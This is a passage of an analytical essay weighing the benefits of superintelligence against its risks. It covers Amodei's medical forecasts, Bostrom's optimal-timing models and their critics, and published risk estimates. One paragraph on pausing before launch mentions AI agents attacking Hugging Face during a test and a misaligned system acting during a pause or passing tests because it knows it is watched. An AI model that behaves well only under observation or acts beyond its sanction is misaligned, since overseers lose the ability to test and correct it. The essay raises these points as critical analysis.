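Amodei admits that these are guesses, and some are better supported than others. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. A century at that pace would cut them by about 87%, so his figure of 95% is bold but not absurd. His claim about lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died, and slowing ageing is a different task. Amodei recognises this but still relies on the long trend. He also notes that nobody could be sure within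 ten years that people would live to 150.

Amodei expects such speed mainly because he thinks most progress in biology comes from a few new tools, perhaps one major one a year. An example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that cleverer researchers would have realised this sooner, that hundreds of similar discoveries are waiting, and that AI could make them at ten times the present rate or more. CRISPR only partly supports this, because biologists spent much of those 25 years finding out what the bacterial system did, which took experiments as well as insight.

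### What faster thinking cannot speed up

Suppose thinking takes 80% of the time in a research project and experiments take the other 20%. If AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by much less. Computer engineers use a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of the time that goes into thinking and *s* is how many times faster the thinking becomes,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8

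A ten-year project would take about two years and one month. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only one more month, because the experiments alone take two years.

Amodei's tenfold increase therefore has to come partly from somewhere else. AI might choose experiments better, or replace some of them with simulations. If it halved the time spent on experiments in this example, the project would go about nine times as fast. Amodei also counts on doing many projects at once. He thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so a thousand laboratories could wait for their cells to grow during the same three weeks. This would produce more discoveries a year without making any single one quicker, though somebody would have to build and equip the laboratories. When one discovery depends on another, the waiting times add up, so Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century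 of progress in one year.

Thinking alone does little to solve some problems. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, and a superintelligence would be in much the same position until somebody built a bigger accelerator. It also could not forecast the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow too quickly.

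A new medicine also has to pass clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics bear him out. A simple trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs roughly this many patients in each group:

*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the average improvement the drug produces and σ is how much patients differ from one another. If the improvement is a fifth of σ, each group needs about 400 patients. If the drug works three times as well, about 45 are enough. A smaller trial costs less and can be recruited faster, but it still can't show in six months whether a drug prevents dementia twenty years later.

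### What Amodei changed in 2026

In 2024, Amodei took the nine-month approval of the COVID-19 vaccines as a sign that a very effective treatment could get through the whole process in about a year. He was less hopeful in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical passage through the American and European regulators at seven to eight years. At that pace, a drug designed two years after the AI arrives would reach patients in the ninth or tenth year, close to the end of even the longest period in his original forecast. He expects so many new drugs that they will overwhelm the regulators unless the regulators change their methods. He wants them to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept, for example, AI predictions of whether a drug is toxic, so that they don't keep requiring animal tests that no longer add anything.

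In his September essay, Amodei repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, but he now counts from the present rather than from the arrival of powerful AI, as he did in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless asks companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He takes the harm delay can do seriously; his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In a 2026 paper on when to build a superintelligence, Bostrom weighed such losses against the danger of building one.

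Amodei was much less confident that AI would help with economic development than with medicine. He also saw no strong reason to think it would favour peace or democracy, because it could help both sides of a conflict. It might even favour dictators by improving propaganda and surveillance.

Amodei also has a large financial interest in how people see AI. Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. His financial interest is a reason to check his claims, which are easier to check than most optimists' because he names diseases, gives dates and lists what might slow progress.

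### Protection from other dangers

A superintelligence might also make humanity safer. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues that the usual warnings become much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity." He concedes that AI could be used to design a deadly virus, but says the same systems could quickly develop a vaccine, perhaps one that worked against all such viruses. He thinks AI could also help with asteroids, runaway climate change, and famines that follow the collapse of supply chains or power grids, so holding it back might deprive people of the tools they need to survive.

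Kaplan's virus example is less reassuring than he suggests, because defending against a virus is harder than releasing one. The defenders have to notice it, make billions of doses of vaccine and persuade people to take them, all while the virus spreads. Amodei similarly writes in his June essay that attackers using biology may have a strong advantage over defenders.

It is also unclear whether any of these protections require a superintelligence. Astronomers mostly need telescopes to find dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. AlphaFold, a program that can do almost nothing except predict the shapes of proteins, helped win its creators a Nobel Prize. Kaplan himself writes that his colleagues at Stanford tell him AI is transforming their research, and he credits "merely the current early wave of AI systems". He doubts that superintelligence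 is a clear idea, so his essay is in effect an argument for advanced AI in general.

Defenders of broader systems can answer that AlphaFold did one part of a biologist's job. People still had to choose the question, plan the experiments and interpret the results, and Amodei's forecast depends on AI doing nearly all of that work. But the forecast doesn't require an AI that also excels at diplomacy, finance and war. A system that was brilliant at biology and mediocre at everything else might bring most of the medical benefits, with less chance of overpowering anyone. Keeping a system that narrow would be hard, because the ability to plan a long research project may be useful for planning almost anything.

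### What AI has delivered by now

The clearest successes are in mathematics, where there are no experiments to wait for. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of results, which The Next Web describes in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many of the papers included Lean proofs that a computer could check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The collection is good evidence that AI can already do large amounts of expert thinking. It is much weaker evidence of what AI can do in medicine, since even a correct theorem is usually far from helping a patient.

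AI's contribution is harder to judge in biology. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Claude may still have added something valuable, but the case would be weak evidence of how much AI shortens research, because people had already done years of the slow part.

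In software, large gains in the work can bring much smaller gains to users. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If programmers wrote code 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give 30% more releases when coding took a little over a third of the time behind each one. This comparison is rough because the study measured activity, not hours, but it fits how programmers work, since they also have to decide what to build, test it, and get other people to agree to it. The downloads suggest another limit, since people may not want much more software than they already have.

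Much larger gains are still possible later. A superintelligence could also do the testing and planning that current tools mostly leave to people. But these figures show that a model's test scores alone are not enough to establish a public benefit.

### Whether the gains would reach everyone

The owners of superintelligent systems may keep most of the wealth the systems produce. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei thinks that AI companies, chip makers and the businesses around them could take in about $3 trillion a year, and that some personal fortunes could run well into the trillions. For comparison, John D. Rockefeller, the richest American of his time, had a fortune equal to about 2% of the American economy, or about $600 billion in today's economy. Elon Musk's fortune had already passed that figure when Amodei wrote.

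a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, gives the optimistic answer. When machines make things more cheaply, customers have money left over, they spend it on other things, and firms hire people to provide those. A worker with better tools also produces more, so employers compete for her and her pay rises. The firm argues that if AI replaced all existing labour, prices would fall to virtually zero, and new industries would employ people and AI together.

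This is a fair account of what happened when machines took over farm work. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and their descendants found other jobs. Amodei accepts that history but would bet strongly against a repeat. Farm workers could move to factories because threshing machines couldn't do factory work. AI could do the new jobs as well as the old ones, so the extra work might mostly go to AI. He does expect people to gain for a while. If AI does 90% of a job, a worker can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. That stops once AI can do the last part cheaply too. Both Amodei and a16z have money in AI, so financial interest alone can't explain their disagreement.

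Prices are also unlikely to fall to near zero for things that require more than labour. Suppose 60% of the price of a new house pays for design and building work and 40% for land and raw materials. Free labour would make the house 60% cheaper, but the price might then rise as richer people bid for the same land.

Amodei suggests that economic growth of 10 to 20% a year might be sustainable, which would leave plenty to share. At 20%, an economy is about six times as large after ten years, so a government could hand out as much as the whole country earns today by collecting 16% of what it would then produce. At 10%, it would have to collect 39%. In June he described the risk as an economy stuck on "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He proposes insurance that tops up the wages of people who have to take worse jobs, and taxes on AI companies or on investment profits, which could pay for a basic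 income.

It is more doubtful that the owners would agree to share. Amodei tells billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one from an angry mob. But he also fears, as Kulveit and colleagues do, that ordinary people will lose their influence once the economy no longer needs their work. If they do, the threat of a tax imposed by the public will weaken at about the time the fortunes become largest, which is a good reason to pass the taxes early.

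People in poor countries have the additional problem that they can't vote for taxes in the countries where the AI companies are. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in five to ten years. He puts the region's income per person at about $2,000. If the population stayed the same, 20% growth would raise that to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, which is close to China's level today. If the population grew by 2.5% a year, income per person would reach about $9,700 in ten years.

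Amodei is more hopeful about health, and with better reason. Once a vaccine exists, each extra dose usually costs little, and health workers wiped out smallpox in the 1970s even though much of the world was very poor. A malaria vaccine that worked after one dose would be far easier to deliver than treatment for every new infection. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Some people will refuse them, as some now refuse vaccines, and he doesn't think it right to force anyone.

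### Whether the promises are definite enough

A 2025 draft chapter from Stellenbosch University, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, objects that enthusiasts rarely explain how great intelligence would solve the problems they list, such as "fixing the climate", which Sam Altman has promised. The chapter points out that intelligence comes in many kinds, and that a bat's abilities are of little use to a chimpanzee. Nobody knows how to build a machine with every kind, and a more limited machine might lack the ability a problem requires. The Technium, a technology blog, likewise lists the idea that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems among several assumptions that have no evidence.

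The chapter's best argument concerns problems such as poverty and climate change, which persist largely because solving them would require many people and governments to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to be effective, cheap, quick and morally acceptable to everyone. Such a solution may not exist, in which case even a perfect mind could not find it. The chapter concludes that it would be reckless to keep building ever more energy-intensive data centres, which warm the planet further, in the hope that a superintelligence will later cool it.

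Amodei's forecast for medicine is specific enough to answer the complaint about vagueness. He names the diseases, describes the kinds of discovery needed and gives a rate of progress. Curing a disease also requires less cooperation than stopping climate change, because sick people generally want to get well, and patients in one country can take a drug regardless of what other countries do. The chapter's doubts about what AI can learn to do rely on criticisms of models from 2024 and earlier, and later results in mathematics count against those criticisms.

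Invention can also sometimes make cooperation less necessary. While clean electricity costs more than coal, every country would rather that others paid for it, but once it costs less, each country gains by switching even if its neighbours don't. A superintelligence could therefore help with climate change by making clean electricity cheaper, without persuading anyone to make a sacrifice, provided that such inventions are possible and people allow them. Amodei cites nuclear power as a working technology that politics held back.

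The chapter argues persuasively against relying on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet to solve climate change. It goes too far when it suggests, without evidence, that trying to build one might itself cause human extinction through climate change. It also gives no reason to forgo the medical research, which could start producing benefits well before anyone had built a superintelligence.

### A life without necessary work

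People might get everything they need and still feel that their lives had no point. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom argues that the loss of paid work is the smaller part of this problem, because sufficiently advanced technology could also make people's efforts in their free time unnecessary. A pill could do as much for someone's health as an hour of running, and a machine could choose her furniture or teach her children better than she could.

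Amodei thinks people can find meaning in their lives even if AI outperforms them. Hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything, he says, and few people mind. He enjoys video games and swimming although others are much better at both, and people still devote their lives to chess even though machines mastered it long ago. He believes that meaning comes mostly from other people. He also suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought our lives empty because we don't hunt.

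These are good answers to the worry that a machine would do everything better, but they are less satisfying for someone who wants to be needed. A swimmer doesn't mind that others are faster, because nobody depends on her speed. A nurse, however, may love her work because her patients would suffer without it. If a machine did that work better, a hospital that kept her on out of kindness would not make her needed again.

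Bostrom suggests several things that could still make such lives good, including pleasure, rich experiences, and activities done for their own sake. The most useful for the nurse are purposes that no machine could fulfil because they require a particular person. For example, if a man wants his old friend at his wedding, a robot couldn't take the friend's place, even if it were more amusing. People could also continue honouring their dead, keeping promises and looking after one another in ways that matter partly because of who does them. That might be enough for many people, though perhaps not for those who now find their purpose in rescuing strangers.

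People's needs for money and for purpose call for different remedies. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the need for purpose was ultimately more important, but that governments could do little about it directly except give people time to adjust. He has also described a subtler danger, in which an AI watches everything a person does and tells her at each moment what to do and say. Her life might go very well yet give her nothing to be proud of. A wise assistant would sometimes withhold help, as a good teacher does, but a company that earns more when people rely on its AI more has little reason to sell them one that does.

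## How the risks are weighed against the benefits

People who expect great benefits from superintelligence but also see a serious risk of catastrophe have to decide whether and when to build it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), is the most detailed attempt to weigh the benefits against the risk. Most of its calculations favour going ahead fairly soon, which surprised readers who knew Bostrom for his warnings about human extinction.

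Critics of AI companies often compare building a superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky heart surgery is a better comparison, because a patient who refuses the operation still has heart disease, while someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe. In an interview in Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, he inverted the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, saying "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine changes radically.

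The comparison depends on a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. Ageing is fatal to each of them but not to humanity as a whole, since new people replace those who die. Bostrom adopts this view for the sake of the analysis and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

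### The 97% figure

Suppose people can expect to live another *L*₀ years without a superintelligence and *L*₁ years with a successful one, and that a failed launch kills everyone immediately. If the chance of failure is *x*, launching gives people (1 − *x*) × *L*₁ more years on average. That is more than *L*₀ whenever

*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. For *L*₁ he imagines that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, which he rounds to 1,400. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

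Bostrom has warned that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this calculation. The calculation shows only when launching would raise average life expectancy. It doesn't account for how the gains and losses fall on different people, or whether the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first. But the paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which encourages the misreading.

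The figure depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If a superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33%. In an interview released in November 2026, Bostrom called 1,200 to 1,400 years perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". However, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long.

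The calculation also assumes that people will not live much longer without a superintelligence. If ordinary research, or an AI that worked only on biology, could raise *L*₀ to 700 years, the threshold would drop to 50%. Readers raised this point in comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and some also suggested cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but noted that anti-ageing medicine has advanced slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

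### What a year of delay costs

People could also postpone the launch while researchers made the system safer. Some people would die in the meantime, and a simplified calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows the trade-off. Let *m* be the share of people who die each year, and *p* the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe. Anyone who dies during a year's wait loses a 1 − *p* chance of a far longer life. The wait is worthwhile if

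fall in risk > *m* × (1 − *p*)

In Bostrom's basic model, the yearly death rate without superintelligence, *m*, is 2.5%, or one person in 40. If the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, *p*, is 20%, waiting a year lowers a person's chance of survival by 0.025 × 0.8, or two percentage points. A year of safety work would therefore have to bring the risk below 18% to make up for the deaths during the wait.

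Bostrom's own model also counts the years people live before the launch, and it lets the risk keep falling by the same proportion every year. It gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
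| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when research reduces the risk at a moderate pace. When research hardly reduces the risk, there is usually little to gain by waiting, and when it reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough. If research did not reduce the risk, launching immediately would be best even at a 95% risk, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years of life averages 70 years, compared with only 40 without superintelligent AI.

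In this model, the best time to launch comes long before the system is safe. If the risk starts high and falls by 10% a year, the best time is when it reaches about 19%. A fall from 50% to 19% takes more than nine years, during which, according to the model, about a fifth of the people now alive would die.

That last figure is too high because the model uses the same risk of death for every age, so an average of 40 remaining years means that one person in 40 dies each year. The actual death rate is lower because most people are decades younger than they will be when they die. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the loss from a year's wait at a 20% risk is 0.6 percentage points instead of two, and a 10% yearly improvement would justify waiting until the risk was below 10%. The correction matters most for short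 waits, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

How much people lose by waiting also varies widely. At a 20% launch risk, a year's delay lowers the chance of a long life by eight percentage points for an old woman who has a 10% chance of dying in that year, and by less than 0.06 percentage points for a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favour an earlier date.

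Bostrom rejects the view that a person of 80 has had a full life and loses little by dying. If that view were right, the young would have the stronger claim, and the best launch date would be considerably later. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

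### Impatience, better lives and caution

The 97% figure treats a year of life in the thirty-third century as if it were worth as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. Bostrom uses it only for impatience, since his models count the chance of dying separately. At a rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. With a constant yearly death rate *m*, a person's remaining life is then worth

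1 / (*m* + 0.03)

of today's years. That comes to about 18 years without a superintelligence and 33 with a successful one, instead of 40 and 1,400. The break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. The effect on timing can be just as large. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

Life after a successful launch might also be better. If each year were twice as good, the break-even risk at the same discount rate would rise to about 72%. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait would shrink from about eleven years to just under seven. Making the later life a thousand times better would not change much more. Once that life is good enough, the decision depends on the chance of reaching it, which people improve both by waiting for safer systems and by avoiding death in the meantime. Impatience can then have the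 opposite effect and favor an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin sooner.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. To allow for this, Bostrom uses a formula in which extra years add less and less value:

value = *Y*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

*Y* is the number of years, after adjusting for quality and discounting, and γ measures how quickly the value of additional years diminishes. He mostly uses γ = 0.26, a typical figure in health economics, and finds somewhat longer waits with it. In the simple sum with no discounting, γ = 0.26 would lower the threshold from 97% to about 93%, and γ = 0.9 would lower it to 30%. Health economists have studied how people choose between lives of ordinary length, so nobody has good evidence about which figure suits a choice between 40 years and 1,400.

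### Where a pause would help most

Bostrom summarises his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should move quickly until the technology exists, then pause before putting it to full use. Once it exists, safety researchers can examine it directly and use it in their research, instead of working on weaker systems and guessing what the real one will be like. He supposes that safety would improve very rapidly for some weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and then ever more slowly. On these assumptions, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some versions, it is worth speeding up the earlier work to reach this period of rapid safety progress sooner.

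He also models safety tests, which researchers run each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. In the model, a system with an 80% risk of causing catastrophe fails a test 80% of the time. People who can respond to the results do better than people who fix a launch date in advance, because they can launch early after a series of passes and wait after failures.

Both models assume that the danger begins at launch and that tests measure it accurately. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt the first assumption, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, before the main model involved was released. A superintelligence with bad aims might act during a pause, before its makers decide to launch it. It might also pass every test if it knew that people were watching, and those results would lead its makers to launch it sooner. Bostrom may still be right that a late pause is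 worth more than an early one, but only if people can contain and study the finished system safely.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong. If it comes too early, it may seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. Development may move to armies or to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent. Bostrom thinks a pause by a leading company that uses up its own lead would carry fewer of these risks, although he notes that such leads last only a few months. He also cautions that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

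### Consent and what people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström does not think this caution excuses the paper, and the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that the caution lets Bostrom promote a rush towards superintelligence and then say, if challenged, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for a later paper that may never appear.

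Häggström also doubts that most people want what the models assume they want. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what risk of death in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question bizarre rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. Nobody has done such a survey, but his guess is plausible for healthy people. A dying patient might well answer differently.

Häggström's main demand is that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. He does not require everyone's consent, because that would amount to a ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom does not mention consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, while a company that launched a superintelligence would risk the lives of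 eight billion people.

Jan Kulveit, first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar criticism in the discussion beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that the paper treats the patient's wishes as irrelevant and leaves the decision to a social planner who adds up years of life. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds first, and that the same analysis could inform whoever ends up deciding about AI. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's question of who has the right to act on it. That question is more pressing because the old and the young have such different interests in when superintelligence arrives.

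Kulveit also pointed out that counting the years existing people would live leaves out other things they want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, so he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He also said that AI could help people understand the world, most of which is already a mystery to them, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the separate analysis of humanity's long-term survival.

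Bostrom's last reply is the weakest. A grandmother who wants there to still be people in 500 years exists now, and extinction would frustrate her wish. Someone who judges a choice by its effects on existing people can therefore count her wish without giving any weight to people who do not exist yet. Bostrom's models leave it out because they measure only the length and quality of people's own lives, a narrower standard than a person-affecting view requires. He did say that he would endorse that standard only as one part of a more complex view.

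One reader tested the standard with a different bargain, in which a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets that life expectancy. Yet almost everyone would call the bargain monstrous, and the gamble seems even worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers are the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes in themselves. These points help explain why the bargain is repellent, but they don't make the gamble better.

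### When future generations count

An impersonal view gives weight to everyone who might ever live. Futurism reports that when an interviewer reminded Bostrom that extinction also means nobody else is born, he said he had been very concerned with that but was now asking a different question. On an impersonal view, deaths during a delay are still terrible, but they do not prevent humanity from reaching a good future later. Delay threatens that future mainly by leaving more time for something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, to destroy humanity first.

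The calculation of the loss from a year's delay can also use *h*, the chance that humanity dies out in a given year from a cause other than AI, in place of the yearly death rate *m*. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that *h* is 0.1% and the launch risk is 20%. The loss from a year's wait is then 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.08 percentage points, 25 times less than with Bostrom's death rate. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait about 29 years, until the risk is below 1%, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model.

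This result is close to what Bostrom himself argued in 2003. He calculated that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Even so, an impersonal view doesn't require people to wait for perfect safety. If other dangers gave humanity a 1% chance of extinction every year, the best wait in the same example would be only about eight years, and people would then accept a launch risk of nearly 9%. Binder (2021) built an earlier model of this kind in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that larger gambles are rational for selfish actors, so better safety techniques may not always make humanity safer. For example, if a new technique cut the risk from 40% to 15%,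 a company that cared only about people now alive might launch immediately instead of waiting for something better.

It is unclear which view people hold. In the discussion beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic asked readers to imagine that everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. He was confident that practically any politician would call this a catastrophe, although on Bostrom's measure nobody would lose anything. Another reader cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which most participants, when asked most plainly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. The critic thought this mostly reflected how hard the future is to predict. Governments do plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and extinction would predictably leave no one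 to benefit from any plan.

Someone who is unsure whether to take the impersonal or the person-affecting view can give some weight to both. But the impersonal view will tend to dominate if its supporters count future lives, because there could be so many. The person-affecting view matters much more if people treat the two like rival parties that have to compromise, which is roughly how Bostrom describes his approach.

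### Outcomes worse than extinction

All these models treat death as the worst that can happen. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor questioned that assumption in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They were concerned with futures that contain far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. A superintelligence might run enormous numbers of programs that could suffer, either as workers or in detailed simulations, and be indifferent to their pain. But they argued that a superintelligence with good goals could also prevent such a future. Without one, a civilisation driven by competition might spread through space and take suffering with it.

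A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warned that if the powerful aligned an AI with themselves alone, everyone else now alive might end up in inescapable servitude. Another replied that masters would have no economic reason to keep servants when machines did everything better. The first answered that rulers have often wanted to dominate people for its own sake. Neither could say how likely this is, but the possibility makes aligning AI with a small group of owners look more dangerous than it would if the only outcomes were success and extinction.

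Adding such an outcome to Bostrom's sum can change the answer completely. Imagine that it lasts 1,400 years and that each year is as bad as ten good years are good. Let *w* be its probability, and suppose there is no risk of extinction at all. Launching then raises the expected value of people's lives only if

(1 − *w*) × 1,400 − *w* × 14,000 > 40

which requires *w* to be below about 9%. Anyone who thinks extreme suffering is worse than this, or could last longer, will get a lower figure. On the other hand, someone who expects terrible suffering in a future without superintelligence has a reason to launch that Bostrom's sum also leaves out.

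### How likely people think a catastrophe is

All of these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, but published figures range from well under 1% to more than 90% and refer to different events. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Earlier that year, he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave a lower figure because other experts disagreed. In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", without specifying what that covered or by when. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% was for a narrower kind of catastrophe before 2070.

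One person's estimate of the risk can vary widely with the wording of the question. In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. A journalist could fairly report either number as his estimate of doom.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of researchers in late 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The median answer was 5%, both for future AI advances in general and for the next 100 years. A third group was asked about the same outcomes resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. But losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster,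 so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each question, but with hundreds in each group, the gap suggests that many had no settled view.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Participants spent months exchanging arguments about the risk of human extinction by 2100, but the two groups' views hardly converged. The median final estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters.

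The superforecasters' good record on other questions is some reason to trust them, but they did badly on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025. The specialists also thought it unlikely, giving it 8.6%. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions, it found no clear link between how accurate people had been and how much they feared extinction. All of these forecasts were made before the systems and incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

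These figures are judgements, because nobody has launched a superintelligence and there are no past outcomes to count. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from millions of houses, and a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. If one superintelligence is launched and people survive, that will not show whether the risk was 1% or 50%. Averaging a thousand guesses doesn't make up for the missing data, but a number is still useful for stating a belief precisely enough to compare it with others.

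Published estimates of the risk also don't fit directly into Bostrom's formulas, where *p* is the chance that everyone dies if people launch a superintelligence at a particular time. Most estimates include the possibility that nobody builds one, and some include outcomes that people would survive. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10% over thirty years, and the chance of a superintelligence in that time at 50%, may believe that launching one carries a risk of about 20%. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch at once when the risk is 5% and to wait more than fifteen years when it is 95%.

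## The argument that a superintelligence would expose wasteful priorities

Bostrom's calculations take what people want as given. They count the years that a superintelligence might add to people's lives or take away. Some writers hope that it would do something else: show people how badly they use what they already have, and so lead them to change what they live for and pay for. The hope appears in interviews, popular books and opinion pieces, and it has no standard academic statement. A reconstruction of the argument needs five premises:

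1. People put much of their effort and money into things that fail to serve ends they themselves hold.
2. A superintelligence would recognise this and could show it in a way that people had good reason to believe.
3. What it showed would move many people to change what they pursue.
4. Governments, companies and other institutions would change as well.
5. The new priorities would be better than the old ones.

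The argument is modest because it relies only on goals people already have, the "ends they themselves hold." The machine would show people where their priorities conflict with those goals, much as a friend might point out that a man who says he works for his family never sees them. This does not require a benevolent machine or moral truths that only a machine could discover. An indifferent machine might be enough if it answered questions honestly and people survived.

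### Who makes the argument

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, blames human beings for the dangers ahead. *AI is gutting workforces* (Burleigh, 2025) quotes him as seeing "absolutely nothing wrong with AI" and a lot wrong with humanity's values, above all those of capitalism. He was speaking to the podcaster Steven Bartlett in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Gawdat describes capitalism as paying a worker one dollar and selling the work for two. He says that once American families had enough of everything after the Second World War, companies could keep growing only by persuading them that they didn't. He compares this to a shop with 60 televisions, where buyers judge one better than another although any would be more than good enough at home.

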